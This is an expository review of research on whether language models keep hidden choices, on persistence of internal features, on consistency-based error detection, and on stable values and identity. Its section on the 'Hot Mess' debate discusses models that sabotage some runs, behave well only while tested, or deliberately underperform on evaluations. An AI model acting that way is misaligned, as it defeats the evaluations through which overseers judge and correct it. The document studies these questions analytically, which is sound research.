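In all five games, ChatGPT claimed to have chosen a number and then contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers were consistent only with 73685, but when the researchers guessed that number, it replied that just two digits were in the right place. When asked for its number at the end, it gave a number in four of the games, each time contradicting at least four of its answers. In the other game, it replied that it had forgotten.

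Scoring a guess is harder than remembering a number, so some of these contradictions could be mistakes in comparing digits. Five games in one language on one account can't separate the two causes. Telling ChatGPT the number at the start, as a control, would help, as naming the object did in the yes-no game.

Avoiding contradictions would not prove that a number existed either. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host with no fixed secret. Before each reply, it picks a new number that fits its earlier answers and responds as if that were the secret, so it never contradicts itself. Its games last 5.92 guesses on average, the same as with an honest host, and the two can't be told apart from the record of a single game. Continuing several copies of the same conversation could reveal the difference, because the host without a secret would pick a number separately in each copy.

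In one proposed fix, an outside program picks the number, scores the guesses and publishes a coded fingerprint of the number before the first guess. At the end, the player can check that the revealed number matches the fingerprint. A match proves that the system kept a secret, but the secret is in the outside program, so the match is no evidence about the model's hidden states.

### A trick with four numbers

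Huang and colleagues' last experiment tests whether a model can change a hidden list step by step. The user tells the model to think of four numbers, such as 3, 8, 5 and 2, and repeat them, which gives 3 8 5 2 3 8 5 2. Moving the first number to the end gives 8 5 2 3 8 5 2 3. Moving the first three numbers somewhere into the middle then leaves a 3 at each end. The user tells the model to set the first 3 aside, and the remaining steps remove everything except the last 3, so the final number always matches the one set aside. In scripted replies, the model claims to have carried out every step, and the user then asks for both numbers.

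Of the 11 models that answered without reasoning first, nine gave matching numbers in less than 6 per cent of 150 trials. The other two were Llama 3.1 8B, at 13 per cent, and Llama 3.1 405B, at 26 per cent. Reasoning models gave matching numbers more often, with rates of 100 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, 97 per cent for o3-Mini and 36 per cent for o4-Mini.

A match is weak evidence of a hidden list because the model gives both numbers in one reply, so it can write any number and then repeat it. About two-thirds of the matches from o1-Mini and o4-Mini involved seven. A reasoning model can also wait until the last question, then invent four numbers and work through the steps in its reasoning. Huang and colleagues accept that such success comes from written working, not latent state persistence. The low scores are more informative because they show that most of these models neither tracked a list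 nor recognised that the two numbers should match.

### Drift in a riddle game

Researchers can also ask the model directly for its secret during a game. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model ten numbered options and told it to pick one secretly. Another model then asked it yes-or-no questions. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which option it had selected. The drift rate is the share of turns on which the answer changed.

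| Model | Drift rate, numbers | Drift rate, objects |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

These models ran at temperature zero, so the changes came mostly from the new text rather than random draws. Nearly every conversation had at least one change. A model that picked one of the ten options at random each time would change its answer on 90 per cent of turns, so most of these models had fairly stable preferences. Claude's rate of change in the number game was 100 per cent, higher than random picking would give.

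Luo and colleagues interpret the changes as an internal belief moving from one option to another. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that there may have been no earlier choice to move away from. Asking the question adds to the text from which the model computes its answer, so the answer shows only which option the model favours at that point.

He tested this with two 2026 models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He told each model to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE", and every run had the same transcript. When he asked for the choice, the answers were spread across all ten options. Since the runs were identical up to the question, the differences must have arisen when the program sampled the answer.

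In a second condition, the prompt stated the secret choice. The models then gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability, and drift fell to almost zero. When asked for the value behind the option number, both models got it right in all 160 cases. This control, which the sum-to-one test lacked, shows that the models could report a secret when the text contained one, so an inability to answer the question did not cause the spread of answers in the first condition.

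Both papers find that these models don't keep to one unstated option, but they disagree about what the drift is. Shkolnikov's account is simpler because it doesn't assume that the model has a belief before the question and that this belief then changes.

Luo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep its answer probabilities close to those it gave when first asked, and its drift rate fell from 37 to 14 per cent. This doesn't establish that the model stores a hidden choice. The training rewarded stable answers directly, so the model may have learned to recompute the same answer from the text.

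### Features that persist along a text

Hidden states do contain information that lasts for many tokens. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measure this with autocorrelation, which compares hidden states at two points in the same text. For layer ℓ and a distance of τ tokens, it is

c_ℓ(τ) = E[h_{t−τ} · h_t]

where h_t is the hidden state at token t, after subtracting the average state and rescaling so that the mean squared length is 1.

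Suppose that, before rescaling, the first number in a hidden state is always 1 in texts about football and −1 in texts about chess, while the second is randomly 1 or −1 at every token. The dot product of two states from the same text averages 1 + 0 = 1, while the dot product of a state with itself is 2. The autocorrelation is therefore 0.5 at any distance, entirely because of the topic.

In five open models, the total autocorrelation over all distances rose with depth. To find out why, Cagnetta and Acevedo used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a hidden state into a small number of active features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic or pattern. Features in deeper layers tended to stay active for longer, although this trend levelled off near the end of the network. Shuffling the tokens' positions largely removed the trend, so it wasn't just a result of some features being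 active more often.

Some of the growth in autocorrelation came from each text's average state. After the researchers subtracted that average, autocorrelation roughly levelled off in the second half of the network. Persistence also varies with depth for features that a model can put into words. According to Cagnetta and Acevedo, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the dominant concept in the hidden states persists most in the middle layers.

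They then removed individual features from the recorded hidden states. Removing one persistent feature reduced the autocorrelation by 3 to 13 per cent, depending on the model and the texts, while removing a briefly active one reduced it by less than 1 per cent. This identifies which features account for the similarity. It doesn't show that the features affect what the model writes, because they recalculated the products from edited vectors without running the model again.

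Features also differ in how long they last. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, first examined ordinary autoencoders and found that features faded more slowly in real documents than in sequences of sentences taken from different documents. They then built an autoencoder that learns a separate persistence λ for every feature:

state at token t = λ × (state at token t − 1) + (1 − λ) × (activation at token t)

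With λ = 0.9, half of a feature's state remains after about 7 tokens, and with λ = 0.99, after about 69. Most features were fast and responded to local patterns such as particular words, while the slowest 1 per cent tracked the text's topic. In records of AI agents' work, the slow features also retained signs of a malicious instruction longer than other features did, when tested up to 350 tokens later.

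The carried-over state in this formula belongs to the autoencoder, not the language model, so a signal that lasts for 350 tokens may partly reflect the autoencoder's own memory. The comparison between real and spliced documents avoids this problem because it uses ordinary autoencoders, which process each token separately.

A model's internal state can also persist from one sentence to the next. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, recorded the hidden state at the end of every sentence in models' written reasoning and sorted the sentences into a few internal states. They compared four base models with versions trained for reasoning. For Llama-8B, the share of sentences that stayed in the previous sentence's state was 0.70 in the base model and 0.82 in the reasoning version, which lengthened the average stay from about 3.3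 to 5.6 sentences. The share rose from 0.74 to 0.79 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen pair but hardly changed for the two smaller Qwen pairs, so the title's claim about persistence holds for only some of the models. Shuffling the sentences sharply reduced persistence, so the states depend on the order of the reasoning.

### Why persistence in the text is not a private choice

In all three of these studies, the model could recompute the persistent information from the text in its context. A chess feature stays active through an article about chess because the words about chess are still there. An experimenter can confirm this by giving the finished text to a new instance, which has made no choices. The new instance will have the same hidden states, autocorrelation and feature lifetimes.

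Evidence that a model has made an unstated choice has to concern something a reader couldn't already tell from the text. An experimenter could write several hundred different openings to the number game, each ending with the reply "DONE", and record which number the model later names most often after each one. If the hidden states at "DONE" predict that number, the model may have computed it before anyone asked.

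Besides predicting the number from the model's hidden states, the experimenter would have to edit the part that seems to represent the number and check that the model's later answers change to match. Prediction alone would not be enough, because hidden states also contain the details of the wording, and a separate program could learn which wordings lead to which numbers. The model should also still give the edited number after several turns of unrelated conversation, however the experimenter asks for it. A model that passed would have kept a choice that appears nowhere in its text, though it would have made the same choice in every unedited copy of the conversation.

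## What agreement across samples says about errors

Developers often sample a model several times to decide whether to trust its answer, assuming that an answer it repeats is probably right. This works well for catching errors that vary between samples, but it cannot catch an error the model makes every time. The mix of repeated and varying errors may also help explain why a model fails.

### Whether correct answers resemble the other samples

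*The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) turns the assumption into three testable claims.

| Name | Claim |
|---|---|
| Sim-Correct | A correct answer is more like the other correct answers than a wrong answer is |
| Sim-Separate | Correct answers are more like one another than wrong answers are |
| Sim-Any | A correct answer is more like the other samples in general than a wrong answer is |

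Only Sim-Any helps someone who doesn't know which answers are correct. Suppose seven of ten samples give the same correct answer and three give different wrong answers. Each correct answer matches six of the other nine, and each wrong answer matches none. If instead three samples are correct and the other seven share one wrong answer, each correct answer matches only two others, while each wrong answer matches six. Sim-Correct still holds in the second case, but anyone relying on Sim-Any would choose the wrong answer.

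Xiao and colleagues tested the claims on eight datasets covering question answering, news summarisation and translating requests into database queries. They drew 30 samples for each item, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, and mostly measured similarity by the share of words in common. All three claims held on average in all eight datasets, but much less reliably for single questions. On one set of factual questions, the researchers had to pool five or six questions at a time before 60 per cent of the groups showed a significant difference for Sim-Any. Even this result overstates the significance, because the test treats pairs of samples as independent although each sample appears in 29 pairs.

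Pooling can also make the averages differ even if right and wrong answers to the same question are equally typical, because easy questions contribute many correct, similar answers and hard ones contribute many wrong, dissimilar answers. The range of temperatures may add to the difference, since samples drawn at a high temperature are likely to be both unusual and wrong. Xiao and colleagues found that mixing temperatures strengthened the effect. The effect was weaker in a model fine-tuned for database queries, perhaps because its wrong answers varied less.

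The usual measure of how well a score detects errors is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. An answer's average similarity to the other samples reached 0.74 to 0.82 on three datasets, compared with 0.62 to 0.75 for the average probability of its tokens. Xiao and colleagues proposed replacing the ordinary average with a geometric or harmonic one, and these reached 0.76 to 0.85. Another existing similarity method measures uncertainty rather than confidence, so its score probably needs reversing. That would change its AUROC from 0.18 to 0.31 into 0.69 to 0.82, about as good as the ordinary average.

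### Agreement and difficulty

Agreement could predict errors only because hard questions cause both disagreement and mistakes. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) checked this in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* by using each question's difficulty alone as a score and comparing it with semantic entropy.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 250 problems | 0.871 | 0.649 |
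| School mathematics, 150 other problems | 0.863 | 0.621 |
| Artificial arithmetic, first run | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| Artificial arithmetic, second run | 0.867 | 0.830 |

Counting the digits and operations in an arithmetic question predicted errors about as well as comparing samples did. On the school problems, disagreement between samples revealed mistakes that difficulty did not, even though the researchers measured difficulty from the worked solutions. The entropy figures alone would not have shown this difference. Five samples per problem scored 0.865, about the same as ten (0.862), while three scored 0.791.

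The result also depends on what counts as an error. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba et al., 2026) tested 46 uncertainty scores on three small models from 2023. Most worked reasonably well on short factual questions but were close to guessing at detecting claims that a supplied document did not support. For one model, response length reached 0.75 on that detection task, better than any of the 46 scores. A score's rank on one dataset barely predicted its rank on another, so a developer has to test a score on the task where it will be used.

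### Errors that every sample repeats

Comparing samples cannot catch an error that appears in all of them. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all have the same meaning. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. As models improve, self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of their errors.

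The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two sets of questions. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise errors from a model's hidden states. Here it was trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.

| Score | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
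| Probe on the model's own hidden states | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Same probe plus a second model's hidden states | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The collapse of semantic entropy follows from the definition. If every sample for a wrong answer has the same meaning, its entropy is 0, and no right answer can have lower entropy. An entropy computed by counting those same samples therefore cannot score above 0.5. The other rows are more informative because they also fall, even though the definition doesn't require them to.

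A second model helps detect repeated errors because different models often repeat different ones. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Part of the benefit may come from the second model being more capable. In one test, a probe that used only the 70-billion-parameter Llama's hidden states scored 0.874, and adding the hidden states of the model that wrote the answers raised the score only to 0.879.

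Repeated errors are common on questions designed to mislead. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, which models learn from human writing. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on this test, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. Wrong answers had higher entropy on average than correct ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the two groups overlapped heavily.

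A model can also agree with itself on wrong answers to difficult science questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examines agreement on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. For 28 per cent of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every replication. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports from the same audit that when more than 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on an answer, that answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time.

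Some of this agreement comes from a preference for an option's letter rather than its content. When the auditors shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content for only 56 per cent of the questions they tested, and GPT-4.1-mini's for 35 per cent. A model that favours the letter C will choose it in every sample, whatever answer it stands for. Shuffling the options between samples makes the content of those choices vary, so measuring agreement on content can reveal the error.

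Voting lowers the chance of a correct answer on questions where the most common answer is wrong, because it discards the samples that were right. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors*, Bahuguna (2026) found that this happened on 57 per cent of GPQA questions for one model and 66 per cent for another. Total accuracy can still rise, because voting helps on the other questions. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) also found that agreement is an unreliable sign of correctness in agents.

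### What token-level confidence adds

Even when all the samples agree, the model's token probabilities may differ between right and wrong answers. Suppose a model gives its chosen token a probability of 0.95. The entropy is 0.29 bits if one alternative has the remaining 0.05 and 0.62 bits if 100 alternatives share it equally, but ten samples would probably look much the same in both cases.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tests this on answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. Agreement between samples was almost useless for separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. The entropy of the token probabilities did clearly better, at 0.686 and 0.732, but it still misranks about three in ten pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

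Semantic Energy uses the model's scores before softmax converts them into probabilities. Adding ten to every score changes the Semantic Energy but leaves the probabilities, and therefore the entropy, unchanged. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes the method as a response to identical wrong answers having zero entropy. The same paper describes CoCoA, which multiplies a confidence score for the greedy answer by that answer's average dissimilarity to the samples. If every sample matches the greedy answer, the dissimilarity and the product are both 0, so CoCoA cannot flag an error that the model repeats every time.

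When errors vary across samples, sampling detects them better than token confidence does. On the 250 school mathematics problems, Pishehvar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.647 for token confidence and 0.871 for semantic entropy. Combining the two gave 0.852, slightly worse than entropy alone. On the artificial arithmetic, token confidence did worse than chance. However, token confidence takes much less compute because it needs only one response, and Agnimo and colleagues found that the probability of the whole response is a strong baseline.

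Where in a sample the experimenter measures confidence also matters. In Bahuguna's experiments, the model gave its final answer as high a probability in samples that disagreed with the majority as in those that agreed. This is expected if a model reasons first, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model writes it. A high probability at that point shows only that the answer follows from the reasoning.

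### Dividing error into bias and variance

Instead of asking whether an answer is wrong, Hägele and colleagues asked how much of a model's error is the same in every sample. They borrowed a method from statistics that divides error into bias, the error of the average prediction, and variance, the spread of individual predictions around that average:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

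Statisticians usually average over many retrained copies of a model. Hägele and colleagues instead kept one model and averaged over repeated attempts at the same question, with at least 30 samples per question. For their multiple-choice tests, they used ten random sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three samples with each. The variance on those tests therefore includes the effects of both changing the prompt and random sampling.

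Squared error gives the simplest version. Each sample is a list of numbers, f, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and y is the same kind of list for the right answer. If f̂ is the average of the samples, then

bias² = Σ (y_c − f̂_c)²

variance = the average over samples of Σ (f_c − f̂_c)²

On a four-option question where A is right, a model that always picks B has answer frequencies f̂ = (0, 1, 0, 0), so its bias² is 1 + 1 = 2 and its variance is 0. A model that picks evenly among B, C and D has f̂ = (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so its bias² is 4/3 and its variance is 2/3.

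| What the model does | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks evenly among the three wrong options | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Picks evenly between the right option and one wrong one | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Picks the right option 90% of the time, otherwise the same wrong one | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

When the model in the last row makes an error, it always picks the same wrong option, yet its error-incoherence is 0.9. If it spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options, the figure would be 0.93. A high value therefore mostly shows that the errors occur on questions the model usually gets right, not that the errors differ from one another.

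For software tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which unit tests, the small automatic checks on a program, each attempt passed. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p). Its error-incoherence on that test, the variance divided by the error, is therefore exactly p, the pass rate. Over many tests, the measure is an average pass rate that gives more weight to tests the model often fails, and it does not reflect how an attempt failed.

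Their main measure for multiple-choice questions uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p_c ln(p_c / q_c)

The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that a sample gave to the right answer, averaged over the samples. It divides into

error = D(y‖f̄) + the average over samples of D(f̄‖f)

The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. Here f̄ is the geometric average of the probabilities across samples, rescaled to add up to one. In the main experiments with commercial models, the researchers asked for a probability for each option so that a model could express doubt. If there are two options and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.8 in one sample and 0.2 in another, then f̄ is 0.5 for each option, the bias is 0.69 nats, the variance is 0.22 nats, and the error-incoherence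 is 0.24.

If a sample is a single letter, the other options have a probability of 0, and the logarithm of 0 is infinite. Hägele and colleagues avoid this by adding 10⁻¹² to each probability. For the model that splits evenly between the right option and one wrong one, the KL version then gives 0.95, compared with 0.5 for squared error. The researchers found the same trends with both versions, but the figures are not comparable.

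### Length, size, difficulty and ensembling

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all leading models in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU (a test of general knowledge), fixed software bugs from SWE-bench, and answered questions about their own attitudes, for example to being shut down.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or the number of actions, in every set of tasks. Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so the researchers also split the samples for each question at the median length. The longer half had higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in both halves.

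This doesn't show that more reasoning causes less consistent errors. When Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* also reports that reasoning makes errors more consistent across samples. A likely explanation for the correlation is that a model writes more when it is wavering between answers, which would make the length a result of the inconsistency. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long argument can plausibly justify more of the options than a short one, whichever model writes it.

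The results for model size were mixed. The researchers sorted MMLU questions by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty, and compared smaller and larger Qwen3 models. On easy questions, larger models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though the rise was noisy. Errors in the answer key could contribute to the pattern on easy questions, since a strong model would contradict a wrong key in every sample, which the calculation would count as bias.

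In a separate experiment, small networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster with size, so error-incoherence rose.

Averaging several attempts reduced error-incoherence, as the theory predicts. With 320 samples per question from o4-mini on GPQA, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, while the bias stayed the same. For a model that splits evenly between two options, averaging ten attempts cuts the variance from 0.5 to 0.05 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.09. Agents acting in the world can rarely use this method, because they can't undo an action and try again.

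### Accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. They argue that capable models will take on longer tasks, where error-incoherence is higher, and that making models larger does not reliably reduce it. They still worry about models that consistently pursue a badly chosen training goal, and conclude that this problem deserves relatively more research.

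The measure is a ratio, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.02 and variance from 0.10 to 0.03, error-incoherence rises from 0.25 to 0.60, although the total error has dropped by seven-eighths. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* makes this objection and asks why a high ratio should reassure anyone about a model's goals. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the “Hot Mess” paper, replied that it should, because any wrong goal would then differ between instances and over time. The researchers also revised their blog post to stress that the measure concerns the make-up of the errors, not their number.

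The reply is too strong. If a model sabotages its work in one run out of ten, always in the same way, 90 per cent of its error still counts as variance, as in the last row of the four-option table. Sohl-Dickstein also argued that a model secretly pursuing its own aims would show up as bias, because it would consistently reach an outcome its developers didn't want. That is true only if the model acts on those aims in most of the runs measured. The critical post points out that a deceptive model could behave well for as long as anyone was testing it.

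Measuring bias also requires a defined target. Multiple-choice questions and unit tests have one, but a request for advice often does not. For open-ended questions about safety, Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the embeddings of the answers varied, and they acknowledge that this limits what the method can show about hidden or open-ended goals. Even with a target, the result may not be meaningful. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0, as Sohl-Dickstein agreed.

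A commenter on the critical post objected that varied actions can serve a single goal. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so an expert player's moves would look inconsistent even though the goal stays the same. The objection matters less when researchers score outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests, than when they compare the actions or texts themselves. One of the paper's authors accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The conference abstract uses the term "incoherence" for the measure, and the current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

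The deepest disagreement is over whether benchmark errors are evidence about a model's goals. A small network that fails to reach the bottom of a curve lacks the ability, and the critical post argues that its bias is not evidence about a capable system that could do as asked but has other aims. Sohl-Dickstein replied that measured trends in small models have often carried over to large ones, and that he trusts them more than thought experiments. But those trends mostly concern how error falls as models grow. No experiment in the paper includes a model known to have a wrong goal, so there is no evidence that such a goal would appear as bias. Researchers could deliberately train a model to have a wrong goal and test whether the measure detects it.

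Even inconsistent failures may have different causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes rerunning failed tasks with small changes. If repeating the original instruction just before the mistake prevents it, the model had probably lost track of the instruction. If offering a way to ask for more information prevents it, the model had probably acted without checking. Failures that persist after both changes are more likely to come from a problem with the model's values. The post predicts that most failures will come from lost instructions, but it doesn't report a test.

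## Whether recurring behaviour shows stable beliefs, values or a self

Even if a model ranks honesty above loyalty in every conversation, repetition alone is not enough to show that it values honesty more. The ranking should stay the same when the question is reworded, when the model is given a new role or context, and when a user who disagrees pressures it to change its answer. The model should also act on the ranking when a task lets it choose between the two.

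Even an answer that passes these tests may be a stock phrase from training, an echo of the prompt or part of the assistant character that most companies train their models to play.

Recurrence is close to a necessary condition for a stable disposition, but it can't distinguish a value from a habit of speech. If a model with a real value would repeat its answer in 95 per cent of tests, as would a model with a stock phrase, while a model with neither would do so in 20 per cent, then seeing the answer repeated multiplies the odds of a value over neither by 4.75. It leaves the odds of a value over a stock phrase unchanged. If the answer doesn't recur, the odds of a value over neither fall by a factor of 16. Consistent errors have the same limitation when used as evidence about a model's goals.

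### Consistent answers to ambiguous questions

Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, used questions with several right answers, so correct answers would not necessarily agree. They gave OpenAI models the start of a number sequence, such as 7, 11, 15. The next number is 19 if the rule is to multiply each term's position by four and add three, but it is 15 under another permitted rule. The model gave the next number in one conversation and the rule in another. The answers counted as consistent if the rule produced both the sequence and the number.

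| Model | Consistent answers | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 67% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 15% |

The last column shows what equally accurate models would score if they picked evenly among the valid answers. Instructing the models to choose at random among those answers hardly changed their consistency, which suggests a strong default.

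These results came from greedy decoding, so Bartsch and colleagues also examined the token probabilities of text-davinci-003, the only one of the three models that provided them. The other correct next numbers almost always ranked above every wrong number, and they concluded that the model computes several possible answers. But the test only compares ranks, so a model could pass it while giving 19 a probability of 97 per cent and 15 a probability of 2 per cent. When the model had to choose a rule instead of a number, it passed at most 30 per cent of the time.

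The model could show this high consistency without holding a belief about the sequence. Rules that multiply and add are common in ordinary text, so the same weights could make them likely in both conversations.

### Models that judge their own output

A model that understands a concept should apply it the same way across tasks. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested this with ten leading models and 491 concepts. Each model produced something to fit a description, then judged in a separate prompt whether it fit. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then tried to solve it. In another, it gave an example of a concept, then judged whether the example was valid. These tests don't need an answer key because they compare each model only with itself.

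The researchers corrected the scores for chance, much as alpha does. The average score across all models was 0.89 for single examples but only 0.60 for lists of examples. When they repeated 200 of the tests five times, 92 per cent of the verdicts matched the most common verdict for that test, so random sampling explains only a small part of the disagreement.

This kind of consistency is useful when a model reviews its own work, because the model then applies the same standard it used in the draft. But on a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, more consistent models made more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for medical knowledge. They estimate that a model scoring 0.2 higher on consistency has about 1.25 times the odds of making a given mistake, which would raise a 30 per cent error rate to 35 per cent. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma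 because the property that makes a model easier to use in automated work is also associated with more errors.

The pattern holds only across models. Within a single model, consistency on a particular concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. The evidence for the dilemma is therefore a comparison of ten models that differ in many other ways. One possible explanation is that some models tend to say yes, since a model that approves whatever it sees will usually approve its own work, including its mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency. The pattern also weakened substantially when they left out one test, which checks whether a model endorses its own correct answer when the explanation is incomplete.

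### Repeated value judgements

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. They scored the answers on ten values, such as security, tradition and benevolence, and compared them with survey answers from about 95,000 people. They describe a model's answers as swinging around a rigid centre, which they take to be its values. Most leading models were closest to a type of respondent that makes up only 10.5 per cent of the people surveyed.

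Some of their evidence has little to do with values. They first show the pattern in a task where models predict the emoji in a tweet and are often consistently wrong. A model that guessed a heart every time would show the same pattern without valuing anything. They also report that 11 of 21 models varied less than the people of any country. But this compares one model's repeated answers with many different people's answers, and one person who filled in the same survey many times would also vary less than a country.

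Their tests of context are more informative. Prompts about social norms significantly shifted eight of the ten values, and prompts about social hierarchy shifted six. Power, stimulation and hedonism moved most. Benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) hardly moved, which makes them better candidates for stable values. But companies train assistants to express similar values, so this stability could instead reflect a habit of speech.

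A value learned in training can still be real, since people learn their values too. Whether it is real depends on whether training changed how the model acts or only how it talks.

How stable a model's values look also depends on how researchers ask about them. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes questionnaire results that shift with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the answer format. Choices between two options can be steadier. In one set of place comparisons, GPT-4o-mini made the same choice 97 per cent of the time when the order was reversed. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), models sorted values by importance ten times. Two Qwen3 models produced the same order every time, while GPT-5.1's orders had an average correlation of 0.47, even at temperature zero. The paper treats this consistency as a measure of reliability only, because a model can repeat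 its order perfectly without the order resembling how people's values fit together.

Roles have a large effect too. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), telling a model to take one party's side in a dilemma, or to follow a particular value, moved its priorities in that direction, although some values shifted less than others. An actor can argue for values he doesn't hold and still have his own, so these shifts don't prove that a model has no values. But they do mean that a profile from one prompt describes the model only in that role.

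Few studies compare stated values with behaviour. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that models' descriptions of their own values changed moderately when the prompt was reworded, while their decisions in tasks guided by a value were highly stable. But both could be stable without matching each other. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that the match matters for safety because a model can't strategically pursue a harmful goal, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test, unless its preferences influence what it does.

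A good test of whether a model's choices match its stated values would include other models as a baseline. If the choices fit another model's stated values equally well, the match could come from the assistant character that both models learned.

### A functional self

*On the functional self of LLMs* asks whether a model's traits add up to something like a self. It defines a functional self as a lasting cluster of values, preferences, outlooks and tendencies, perhaps including goals, that differs from both the trained assistant character and the roles a prompt can assign. The definition makes no claim about consciousness. The essay considers three possibilities:

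- The model has a self that differs from the assistant character.
- The model has fully absorbed the assistant character, which is then its self.
- The model has no self, only a collection of roles, with the assistant as the default.

Sampling the default assistant many times can't show which of the three is true, because they all predict much the same answers. The essay suggests measuring how much further training it takes to remove a trait, on the hypothesis that the traits that are hardest to remove are the most central. This test would need a control, since a superficial habit, such as using bullet points, might be equally hard to remove.

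The Artificial Self, a 2026 research project, tested which identities models prefer. *Models differ in identity propensities* describes how the researchers used a system prompt to give each of 15 models one of seven identities, then had the model rate switching to each identity from −2 to +2. They ran ten trials for each starting identity and shuffled the order of the options. The averages below exclude ratings of the identity a model already had.

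| Identity on offer | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The model's trained weights | +0.59 |
| The same description in different words | +0.58 |
| The model's character | +0.58 |
| A professional role | −0.02 |
| Membership of a research programme | −0.81 |
| A list of rules | −0.96 |
| The weights description with contradictions added | −1.72 |

The ratings barely changed when one description was reworded, but they were much less stable when the starting identity changed. In a second experiment, with 13 models and six coherent identities, models chose the identity they already had in 75 to 96 per cent of trials, depending on the identity. Models told that they were only the current conversation rated that identity 4.95 out of 5, and models told that they were a character rated the character identity 4.96. Much of the agreement between trials therefore came from the prompt.

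Eleven of the 13 models preferred to be a character when given only a one-line prompt that named the model and called it an AI assistant. These models came from several companies, so the preference isn't limited to one company. According to the post, some of the results may be due to how companies train models to talk about themselves.

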